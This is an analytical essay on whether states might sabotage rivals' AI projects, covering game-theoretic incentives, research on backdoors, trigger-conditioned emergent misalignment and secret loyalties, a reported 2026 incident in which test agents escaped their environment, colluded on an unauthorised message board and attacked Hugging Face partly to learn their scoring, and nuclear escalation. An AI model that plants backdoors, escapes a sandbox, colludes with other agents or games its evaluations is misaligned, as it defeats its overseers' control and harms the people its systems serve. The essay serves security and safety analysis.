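| Sabotage only delays the rival, averting a quarter of the loss | 40% × 25 = 10 | 50% × 40 = 20 | No |
| The project has only a 30% chance of being dangerous | 40% × 30% × 100 = 12 | 50% × 40 = 20 | No |
| The rival hardens, but would rarely identify the saboteur | 10% × 100 = 10 | 10% × 40 = 4 | Yes |

The last case most resembles a backdoor. The hypothetical backdoor with an 8.4% chance of working would be worth 8.4 here, still more than 4. Using it would stop being worthwhile if the chance of identification rose above 21%. For an unreliable weapon, avoiding blame may matter more than improving the chance of success.

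Hardening against sabotage lowers the saboteur's chance of success, but it takes time and the saboteur may see it coming. If a state expects its chance of successful sabotage to fall from 40% to 10% by next year, it has a reason to act now. This gives some support to MAIM's advice against sudden hardening, although a state that follows that advice remains exposed to sabotage.

Speeding up can also increase the expected harm from sabotage. When a state accelerates its AI project, its rivals have less time to recruit an insider or poison a dataset, and less time to check whether the project is really dangerous. A government that fears missing its chance may then choose a quicker and more visible attack.

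Doubt about the danger ought to encourage restraint, as in the fourth row of the table, but it may not if officials think their country's survival is at stake. If they put the loss at 1,000 instead of 100, sabotage is worth 120 even with only a 30% chance that the project is dangerous. A state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might reason this way sooner than China because it has less hope of catching up.

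### Racing and sabotaging at once

Sabotage can be worthwhile for the attacker without deterring the developer. Suppose that success would be worth 100 to the developer and that the project costs 5. If sabotage is the only threat, the developer should continue as long as

(1 − *p*) × 100 > 5,

which holds until the saboteur's chance of success reaches 95%. In the starting case, sabotage pays above 20%. Anywhere between 20% and 95%, one state should sabotage and the other should keep building.

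These numbers are invented, but the gap is wide because the prize is worth far more than the developer gives up by trying for it. At a 40% chance of sabotage, the saboteur would have to add an expected punishment of more than 55 to make the developer stop. That is nearly three times the retaliation the saboteur expects for itself, and such a punishment would probably provoke more retaliation.

A formal model supports the same conclusion. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. For example, each country might get 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both commit sabotage. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Sabotage earns a country one more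 point whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 1 instead of 3.

In RAND's model, too, cooperation produces the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Repeating the game made the competition worse, as did adding new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Repetition often helps in other games, because each side can punish the other's last betrayal. Backdoors would make cooperation harder still, because a state can't punish sabotage that it hasn't found.

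The threat of sabotage could speed up a race. Mazarr argues that a country which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. That possibility gives a country whose project is nearly finished a reason to hurry. When a project is years from completion, the threat mainly adds costs and delay, as Hendrycks and Khoja say.

Governments may also have reasons to slow down besides threats. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* describes a game-theory paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who conclude that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose by raising the risks of war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. A government that believed this would want a way to stop without letting its rival win.

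Delaney thinks Washington would be more willing to back down if Beijing limited its own projects in return, and that a China worried enough to commit sabotage would probably accept such limits. Holding back would then no longer mean falling behind. But any backdoors either side had already planted would remain, and inspectors who counted chips and visited data centres would not find them.

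## Could sabotage make a rival lose control of its AI?

Nobody has shown sabotage leading to an AI that no one can stop, but experiments support some of the steps towards it. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it harmful in ways the trainer never asked for. Losing control of the model would take several more steps, and the evidence for those is weaker.

The table lists six ways sabotage might contribute to a loss of control, graded by the evidence for each. "Demonstrated" means researchers have produced the effect in AI models, "by analogy" means something similar has happened elsewhere, and "conjectural" means the case rests on argument. The grades apply only to the mechanism, because the last step to a loss of control is conjectural in every row.

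| Mechanism | Grade |
|---|---|
| Narrow tampering spreads to other behaviour | Demonstrated |
| Someone other than its maker takes over a backdoor | By analogy |
| A model learns a secret loyalty imperfectly | Conjectural |
| A developer hurries or loses trust in its safety tests | Conjectural |
| A backdoor returns to its maker's country | By analogy |
| Investigators mistake an accident for sabotage, or the reverse | By analogy |

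Whether sabotage could cause a loss of control depends partly on how the term is defined. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a hypothetical state in which the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. A model that foreign spies had taken over could fit that description, but it would not meet the stricter definition that Bengio and colleagues use, because the spies would still control it.

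### Bad code and praise for Nazis

In February 2025 Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and his colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that a model trained to write insecure code had also begun to praise Nazis and say that AI should enslave humans. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They adapted this material from the *Sleeper Agents* study, so the model was trained to do much the same thing that a state might want a rival's coding model to do.

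The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly harmful answers to a selected set of innocent questions 20% of the time, and to a larger set 5.9% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The original almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less affected, and GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless someone asked it for code.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that a control model trained on the same requests with secure answers showed no misalignment. Neither did a second control, trained on the same insecure answers but with requests that asked for flawed code for educational purposes, which suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. Betley's team also compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken one, trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused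 such requests much more often but gave worse answers to harmless questions.

In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared, and the wider misalignment also appeared only with the trigger. A state that planted a backdoor to produce bad code might therefore also make the rival's model broadly hostile without meaning to, and the rival's ordinary tests would miss both.

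A saboteur might even create a trigger without choosing one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the models were instructed to format their answers as Python code, the rates rose to 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1.

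The cue doesn't have to involve programming. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. They call their set-up small-scale and artificial, but point out that harmful examples in real training, whether accidental or planted, would also be mixed with a lot of harmless data.

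### How far does it spread?

Researchers disagree about the cause. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they associate with toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, training on bad code pushes the model towards a kind of character it had already learned in pre-training.

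In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that the training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a morality questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

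In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The effect of tampering may therefore depend partly on the model itself, which a saboteur outside the company might never have seen.

The explanation based on intention now looks weaker. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained on insecure code requested for educational purposes gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, against 1.8% to 5.3% for the ordinary insecure-code models. The margins of error overlap widely, so the educational versions may not be worse, but they don't look safe. Dubiński and colleagues found that educational versions of GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question resembled their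 training data.

The rates are unreliable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material, and got rates of 5.88% with unpopular tastes in art and 4.52% with toilet humour. These figures are close to the 5.9% for insecure code, though the models and scoring differed. Some of the damage may come from training data being unusual, whether or not it is malicious.

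Models also vary enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. If a behaviour's rate rises from *b* to *t*, their score is

(*t* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*),

so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The method of fine-tuning may have reached too little of Qwen's unusual network to affect it, so the low score doesn't prove that newer models are safer. Averaged across the eight models, insecure code produced no misaligned answers at all to Betley's original eight questions, but it did increase discriminatory answers, with a score of 0.18.

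All this is good evidence that the effects of narrow tampering can spread, but most of it concerns answers in a chat. The models did not make long-term plans or prevent anyone from shutting them down. Owain Evans, the founder of Truthful AI, described them as inconsistent, giving both good and malicious replies. A separate test by Wang and colleagues came closer to showing a loss of control. They trained a model on real coding tasks, where it learned to exploit the scoring. The model did not become broadly misaligned, but it was more likely to deceive people and undermine oversight.

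### Juniper's changed lock

A backdoor can end up benefiting someone other than its maker. The best precedent is from 2015, when the American company Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewall software.

The firewalls used random numbers to encrypt traffic, and part of their random number generator was Dual EC, a method that the NSA had promoted. Dual EC relies on two public points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. Anyone who knows the secret number *d* for which

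*P* = *d* × *Q*

can use a short stretch of output to predict what comes next, and so read the encrypted traffic. Cryptographers had warned of this in 2007. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had designed Dual EC as a backdoor, although the agency never confirmed it.

Juniper used its own *Q*. In 2012 intruders replaced it with theirs, which gave them a way to decrypt the traffic. The replacement would also have stopped anyone who held the secret number for Juniper's original *Q* from doing the same. Because a suspected backdoor was already there, the intruders only had to change *Q* rather than build a backdoor from nothing. Bloomberg later reported that the company's investigators had linked the intrusion to Chinese hackers.

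Many backdoors in AI models would be easier to take over than this. If the trigger is a phrase, anyone who discovers it can use it, and Microsoft's scanner and Khilar's method can both recover some triggers. Someone who found a backdoor that requires a digital signature, like the one in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, couldn't use it without a valid signature. But an intruder who could alter the model might replace the key that checks signatures, as Juniper's intruders replaced *Q*.

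If a third party took over a backdoor and changed its key, that party would control the model. The state that planted the backdoor could no longer call off the operation, and the model's owner might not know that there was one. An agreement between the two governments to leave each other's AI alone would not bind a third country or a criminal group that held the new key. There is no publicly known case of this happening to an AI model.

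### Loyal to nobody

AI developers already have trouble making a model pursue the goals they intend, and a state that tries to plant a secret loyalty faces a version of the same problem. The state may have to solve it with a small amount of poisoned data and no chance to test the finished model. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a leading model already knows who the Chinese Communist Party is and how a loyal agent would behave. The hard part is making the model pursue the party's interests.

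If sabotaged training teaches a model to hide its aims from its developer but gives it only a vague idea of whom to serve, the model could deceive its developer and also ignore the saboteur. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list a similar failure, goal misgeneralisation, among seven warning signs of loss of control. A model with this fault competently pursues an aim that fitted its training but is wrong in a new situation.

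*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes secret loyalties from emergent misalignment because a loyalty benefits a particular person or group. An imperfect loyalty could blur that distinction. One of Lamerton and Roger's models favoured politicians it was never meant to serve, which is some evidence that loyalties can go astray. But their more carefully trained models missed about 30% of their cues and behaved normally when they did, so a failed loyalty may usually leave a fairly ordinary model.

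Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, assumes that developers will be able to align leading models but will struggle to detect misalignment. If developers can align these models, a skilled saboteur may be able to plant a loyalty that works as intended. If they can't, the saboteur is more likely to produce an agent that follows nobody, though the developer might produce one even without sabotage.

Another obstacle is that the rival might discover the sabotage. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says that investigators could probably catch a secret loyalty today just by questioning the model, though this may change as models get better at keeping secrets. Questioning did not expose the loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's models, but those loyalties were much narrower than the kind that could guide an agent through many situations.

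### Hurrying and doubting the tests

A developer might also lose control of its AI because of how it reacts to sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state making a "hurried bid for superiority" could lose control of its AI. They propose using the threat of sabotage to deter such bids, but the threat could also give a state a reason to hurry.

Take a developer whose new system has a 10% chance of escaping its control. Six months of safety work would cut this to 2%, but in each of those months there is a 2% chance that a rival ruins the project. If the developer goes ahead immediately, its chance of success is 90%. If it does the safety work first, the chance is

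0.98⁶ × 0.98 ≈ 87%.

Under the threat of sabotage, a developer that cared only about success would skip the safety work, even though the work would remove four-fifths of the danger of losing control. Without that threat, it would do the work and have a 98% chance of success. If the developer also cared how it failed, then in this example it would do the safety work even under threat, as long as losing control would harm it at least 40% as much as success would benefit it. The argument therefore holds only if a developer is both afraid of sabotage and rather careless about accidents. Such developers may exist, but no one has shown that fear of sabotage has made one cut its safety work.

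A developer might also stop trusting its tests. Bengio and colleagues report that tests have become less reliable because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in them. Possible tampering adds to the problem because developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, and they would have to consider whether the grader had been tampered with too.

Distrust could make a developer more careful, or it could lead managers to ignore real warnings. An engineer who wants to stop the project after an alarming result may have to argue with a colleague who says a foreign saboteur corrupted the test data. If a saboteur really had corrupted the tests, the developer might make the opposite mistake and release a dangerous model because it had passed. Dubiński and colleagues warn that tests can give such false confidence even when nobody has tampered with them.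 After training on 10,000 harmless examples, their insecure-code version of GPT-4o looked safe on the standard questions, but it still gave harmful answers about 0.4% of the time when the prompt contained the coding cue.

### Coming home

A state's backdoor might end up in its own country's systems. Something similar has happened with ordinary malware. In June 2017, NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, but the victims included Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company.

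Sabotaging a rival's AI models could harm the saboteur's own country in several ways. Any developer could train on poisoned web pages, including developers in the saboteur's country. An American backdoor in a popular Chinese open-weight model could reach American software, since Cursor has already built a coding model on Kimi K2.5. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, describes how Hugging Face, an American company, used the Chinese model GLM 5.2 to analyse a cyberattack in July 2026. If American intelligence had secretly corrupted that model, it might have weakened Hugging Face's defence against the attack.

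Distillation is a less certain route. A backdoor with a rare trigger would seldom affect the answers that the new model learns from, so it would probably not transfer. A general disposition could transfer more easily. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a model on lists of numbers produced by another model that had a preference for owls. The new model acquired the same preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. But this mostly worked when both models had started from the same base model, and companies in rival countries often use different ones.

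Secrecy would make a backdoor harder to deal with if it spread back to the country that planted it. The intelligence agency responsible might be the only organisation that knew about it, and warning the country's own developers would risk exposing the operation. The agency would also have to notice that those developers were using the affected model or data.

### What investigators needed at Hugging Face

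If investigators mistake an accident for sabotage, the developer may spend months looking for a spy and keep using a dangerous training method. If they mistake sabotage for an accident, the developer may correct the training but leave the backdoor in place. Either mistake could let the same problem return in a more capable model.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much information it takes to explain what AI agents have done. It took place on 11–13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The agents had found a weakness in the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them and got out. For several days, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not that another American company's AI was responsible.

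Hugging Face had records of the attackers' commands and tools. Sherman reports that the company tried to analyse them with leading AI models from other providers, but the models' safeguards blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack. Hugging Face therefore used GLM 5.2, which it could run without those restrictions.

Investigators could not explain why the agents acted as they did without records that only OpenAI had. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, examined the agents' reasoning and communications for a report in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI first said the agents were looking for information that would help them pass their tests, which Sherman likens to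 finding the answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

The explanation was still changing five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, even though the companies were cooperating and an outside group had access to the agents' reasoning. A foreign government would have had far less evidence. Even the agents' reasoning could show only what they were trying to do. To rule out tampering, investigators would also have to check the training data, earlier copies of the models and the records of who had access to them. There is no public evidence that a saboteur was involved in the attack.

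Hugging Face detected the activity and stopped it, so this was also not a complete loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use that term only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The incident is evidence, by analogy, about how hard it is to explain an agent's conduct.

### Could sabotage make the world safer?

Sabotage may make a rival less likely to lose control of its AI. An AI system has to be capable to escape human control, so a saboteur who makes a model less intelligent or less able to act alone also makes it less able to escape. This argument is strong for crude sabotage but applies much less to backdoors, which are meant to leave the model's abilities intact.

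Tampering can also damage a model's behavior more than its abilities. Costa and Vicente scored the alignment of four models on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

None of the four models scored statistically detectably lower on a test of general knowledge after training on the insecure code. A rival that watched only for falling test scores could therefore miss the change in behavior.

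Sabotage could also delay a rival that is rushing towards a system it can't control. Even a few months might let researchers improve their safety methods, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be able to disrupt such projects. The benefit depends on whether the developer uses the delay to study its model more carefully or only to hunt for the saboteur and catch up. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI was responding to its own agents' behaviour, and a company that blamed a foreign rival might respond differently.

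Emergent misalignment may be fairly easy to reverse as well. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. They did not test their models with the kind of cue that revealed remaining misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' models, but harmless training had removed most of the misalignment in those models too. A developer that trains its models on plenty of good examples may undo a lot of the damage without knowing about the sabotage.

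No known case of state sabotage has caused a loss of control over an AI. States have used malware against each other for decades, so this is reassuring about older forms of sabotage. It is much weaker evidence about backdoors in AI models, because no state has been publicly proven to have planted one, and so there is no record of how often they go wrong. Older malware is also an imperfect guide, because it could only follow its makers' instructions, as NotPetya did even when it spread far beyond Ukraine, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face found their own way out.

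## Could sabotage start a conflict that neither side wants?

Sabotage could start an unwanted conflict if a government mistook spying, or an ordinary fault, for the beginning of an attack. It could also do so if a state that had put a backdoor or other hidden tampering in its rival's AI refused to compromise because it felt sure of winning. There is no public record of either happening with AI. Cyber operations have seldom led to fighting between states, but little of that evidence comes from crises between nuclear powers.

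### Breaking in before there is a quarrel

A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI usually has to start work before the day it needs to attack. Hoffman, whose study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined AI systems that guard computer networks, therefore expects attackers to break into the developer's network in peacetime. Without inside knowledge, they would have to guess how to fool the system, and repeated guesses might alert the defender.

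The defender has a similar reason to break into the attacker's network. Retraining a system to resist one trick can leave it open to another. Hoffman cites researchers who defeated 13 defences that had seemed to work. A government that can't prepare for every trick would like to know which one its adversary has ready. The two governments may therefore break into each other's networks in peacetime, even if each only wants to protect itself.

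Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma. One state's efforts to make itself safer frighten another, which responds in kind. Ben Buchanan applied the idea to computer networks in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016). An intruder who came to spy also has the access needed for an attack, so the victim has good reason to assume that one is planned.

AI makes the victim's position harder. Hoffman points out that if a government found an intruder in its training network, it might have no quick way to tell whether the intruder had discovered a flaw that would defeat the system. The government would also have to consider whether the intruder had planted one.

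When an intrusion is discovered may matter more than when it happened. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Buchanan and Cunningham examine a crisis between the United States and China because any escalation risk peculiar to cyber operations should be easiest to see there. Hoffman uses their argument to describe a government that discovers an intrusion from months earlier during a crisis. The intruder may have been doing routine spying, but the victim may think an attack is imminent and strike first.

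An attack designed for one version of a model may fail on the next, so an intruding state that expects its rival to retrain may also be tempted to use the attack while it still works.

Hoffman calls this a possible worst case and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He adds that if researchers learned to make AI systems robust, defenders would have less need to spy on attackers. But attackers would have more reason to sabotage a system during its development, since they could no longer count on fooling the finished one.

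### The trouble with a secret advantage

Even if neither side misreads the other's actions, a successful implant can make a dispute harder to settle. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) starts from the idea that states often fight because they disagree about who would win. Nuclear weapons reduce this disagreement because states can parade their missiles, so each side knows roughly how destructive a war would be. But the owner of a cyber weapon, like the owner of a backdoor, has to hide an advantage that might otherwise have persuaded the victim to back down.

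A worked example shows the problem. Two states dispute a territory whose value we can set at 1. State A expects to win a war with a probability of 50%. State B has secretly planted an implant in A's targeting software and expects to win with a probability of 80%. War would cost each of them a tenth of the territory's value. State A will therefore accept no less than

0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4,

and State B no less than

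0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

The two demands add up to 1.1, so no division of the territory satisfies both. In general, if the states put their own chances of winning at *a* and *b*, and war would cost them *c* and *d*, they can't reach a settlement when

*a* + *b* − 1 > *c* + *d*.

The left side, 0.3 here, is how far their combined confidence exceeds what is possible. The right side, 0.2, is the total losses from fighting.

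| Situation | A's minimum | B's minimum | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No implant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Secret implant | 0.4 | 0.7 | Nothing (0.1 short) |
| Implant that A knows about but can't counter | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

B can't solve this by telling A about the implant. A would stop using the software, which would return both sides to the first row, where B could get at most 0.6 from a settlement. B expects 0.7 from fighting, so it keeps quiet. A could promise to leave the implant alone, but B would be foolish to believe that. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

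The example depends on B trusting its implant. Suppose that the implant raises B's chance of winning to 80% if it works and leaves it at 50% if it fails. If B thinks it will work with a probability of *q*, B's overall chance is 0.5 + 0.3*q*, and there is no settlement only if

0.3 × *q* > 0.2,

which means that *q* must be more than two-thirds. The backdoor in the earlier invented example had an 8.4% chance of working. A government that knew this would settle easily. One that wrongly believed it had a reliable weapon might not.

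Higher losses from war also make a settlement easier. If fighting caused each side losses of 0.15 or more, the two could agree even with the implant in place, and the losses from a nuclear war would be far greater. An implant in a nuclear command system is so dangerous because it could weaken this incentive to settle. If B believed that A's missiles would not launch, B could expect to win a war with few losses.

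Gartzke and Lindsay also consider what happens if the target finds the implant, or thinks it has found one. Their table covers a confrontation in which each nuclear state hopes the other will back down.

| | There is no implant | There is an implant |
|---|---|---|
| The target detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| The target detects one but can't fix it | The rival can bluff, or the target may strike first | The rival can extract concessions, or the target may strike first |
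| The target detects one and fixes it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

Some researchers expect the danger to be greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is more likely to succeed at sabotage and the weak one is less likely to notice it. They also consider the United States and China a dangerous pair.

### An implant near the nuclear forces

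A saboteur may hit a nuclear system without meaning to. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at the Hoover Institution, described how this has become easier. Early in the nuclear age, a few satellites only watched for missile launches, and everyone knew that attacking them would be extremely provocative. Many more sensors can now help detect a launch, and AI can combine their data. But some of these sensors also track shipping or the weather, so an attacker can't easily tell which ones matter to the nuclear forces. Specialists call this mixing of nuclear and other tasks entanglement.

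Military planners are adding to the risk of such a conflict. The US strategy for linking its forces in a single command network relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications with that network. A fault in the AI could then affect what commands reach the nuclear forces or what commanders believe is happening, even if AI doesn't decide when to launch.

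Backdoors could cause entanglement of their own, because a model built on a tampered one may inherit its backdoor. A state might corrupt a model to disrupt its rival's supply trucks, and the rival might later adapt the same model to interpret radar data. Investigators who found the backdoor in the radar system would have little reason to think it was meant for the trucks.

A state that found a backdoor would have to decide what kind of operation it was. James Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* distinguishes spying, which collects data without otherwise harming the system, from attacks that interfere with how the system works. A dormant backdoor falls between the two because it has done no harm yet but has no innocent use.

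A government that found an implant in its warning system could conclude, with some support from Cold War history, that its rival planned to destroy its nuclear forces. Gartzke and Lindsay describe CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme known through documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It reportedly included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders, though the details remain sketchy. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that nobody would seriously plan to blind an enemy's nuclear forces without also planning to destroy them, because the enemy would eventually recover and expect an attack.

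Lindsay (2019) emphasises that gaining secret control of a nuclear command system is very hard. That difficulty makes a successful attack unlikely, but it does less to prevent a panic, because an implant that would never have worked could still frighten the people who found it.

### A fault that looks like an attack

Nuclear warning systems have often gone wrong without enemy interference. Gartzke and Lindsay list false signs of an attack at NORAD, the North American air defence command, that came from faulty computer parts, loose circuits and a training tape loaded into a live system. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, who interviewed Schneider for the Texas National Security Review, recalled another false alarm from a book by Scott Sagan. As she remembered it, a bear climbing a fence set off the alarm, which nearly had disastrous consequences.

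In a crisis, the same fault looks more like sabotage. Suppose that a warning system has a 5% chance of failing by accident in a given week, and a 50% chance of failing if a rival has sabotaged it. In quiet times, officials put the chance of sabotage at 1%. If the system then fails, they should raise it to

(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%.

During a confrontation they might start at 20%, and the same failure would then raise the chance to

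(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 71%.

Officials could reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because it depends heavily on how much they already distrusted the rival. A third state could exploit that distrust by planting something that looked like the rival's work.

Checking records and running tests could correct such a mistake, but that takes time, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face. In a military crisis, governments might have to decide in hours, and they would put little trust in the rival's denials. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026 might help, if each side was willing to believe what the other said over it.

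### Losing faith in everything at once

An attacker might not need to break an AI system if it could make the owner stop trusting it. Hoffman cites a 2015 accusation that the Russian security company Kaspersky had uploaded fake malware samples to a shared database so that rivals' antivirus programs would flag harmless files. Kaspersky denied it. An attacker could similarly make a defensive AI system raise so many false alarms that its owner switched it off.

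If an army found a single backdoor in the base model behind its targeting, logistics and intelligence systems, commanders might withdraw all of those systems on the same day. The army would be weaker until it had replacements, and its rival might know that. Fearing an attack, the army could put its forces on alert, and the rival could mistake the alert for preparation to attack.

The discovery could also have the opposite effect. Gartzke and Lindsay note that a state that learns it is weaker than it thought may decide to compromise. How states are likely to react is partly an empirical question, and the evidence from cyber operations is more reassuring than the theory.

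### Why cyber operations seldom escalate

Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, ask why cyberattacks have not set off the escalation spirals that many officials and scholars predicted. They cite a survey by Brandon Valeriano and colleagues of incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014, which found that states mostly responded to minor incidents, and usually with about the same severity. Borghard and Lonergan found only two cases in which a state answered a cyber operation with military force: American drone strikes on the Islamic State group in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas in 2019. Neither target was a state with much ability to escalate in return.

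They give four reasons for this restraint:

- a state that wants to retaliate may not have a suitable cyber weapon ready, because it first has to get into the right network;
- a cyber weapon's effects are uncertain and often small;
- using one may expose secret access that is worth more for spying;
- most cyberattacks do too little damage to justify a response with bombs or missiles.

Whether a country retaliates may depend on how an attack was carried out as well as on the damage it did. For *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed Americans about hypothetical attacks. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation by force against a cyberattack than against a conventional attack, even when they thought the effects were comparable. The study measured public opinion, though, and presidents may have better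 information and different worries.

Exposed operations can have consequences even when they don't provoke military retaliation. In *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine* (War on the Rocks), Buchanan (2017) criticises research by Joshua Rovner and Tyler Moore that found little backlash. He points out that after the revelations about American spying, countries such as Brazil began laying their own internet cables, many governments tightened their rules on keeping data within their borders, and several set up cyber forces. An exposed AI backdoor might similarly lead to separate technology industries and more sabotage, which could make a later crisis worse even if the exposure didn't start a war at the time.

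### What 580 players did

The best evidence on how people might use a secret weapon in a nuclear crisis comes from a wargame. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer recruited 580 players, including soldiers, officials, academics and students, and divided them into 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country in a dispute with an equally powerful, nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

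The researchers randomly gave teams an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit was a secret way to cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. It was highly likely to work, but nobody knew how long the access or the effect would last. Teams with a vulnerability learned that the neighbour had the same exploit against them.

| Team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
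|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with an exploit did in the second. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 29 teams, so 21% is about six teams and 11% about three. The difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance, but chance is a much harder way to explain the difference between teams with and without an exploit.

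Having an exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use the exploit alone, 19 planned to combine it with other means such as air strikes, and four planned to use other means alone. Just over 30% of the teams that had received no exploit included one in their plans anyway, which suggests that players had great faith in such weapons before the game began.

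Knowing about a vulnerability had nearly the opposite effect. In the group with only a vulnerability, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. No team cited fear of the vulnerability in its plan as a reason to use nuclear weapons.

But the players also took precautions that make an accidental launch more likely. Some teams gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons or planned to automate the launch, so that the neighbour couldn't prevent it by attacking the central command. One team authorised commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful attack on the command network alone.

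Nobody played the neighbour, so the teams never had to deal with its response. The game is therefore much better evidence of how people choose their opening moves than of how a conflict might escalate. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, to see whether cyber weapons would matter even under those conditions.

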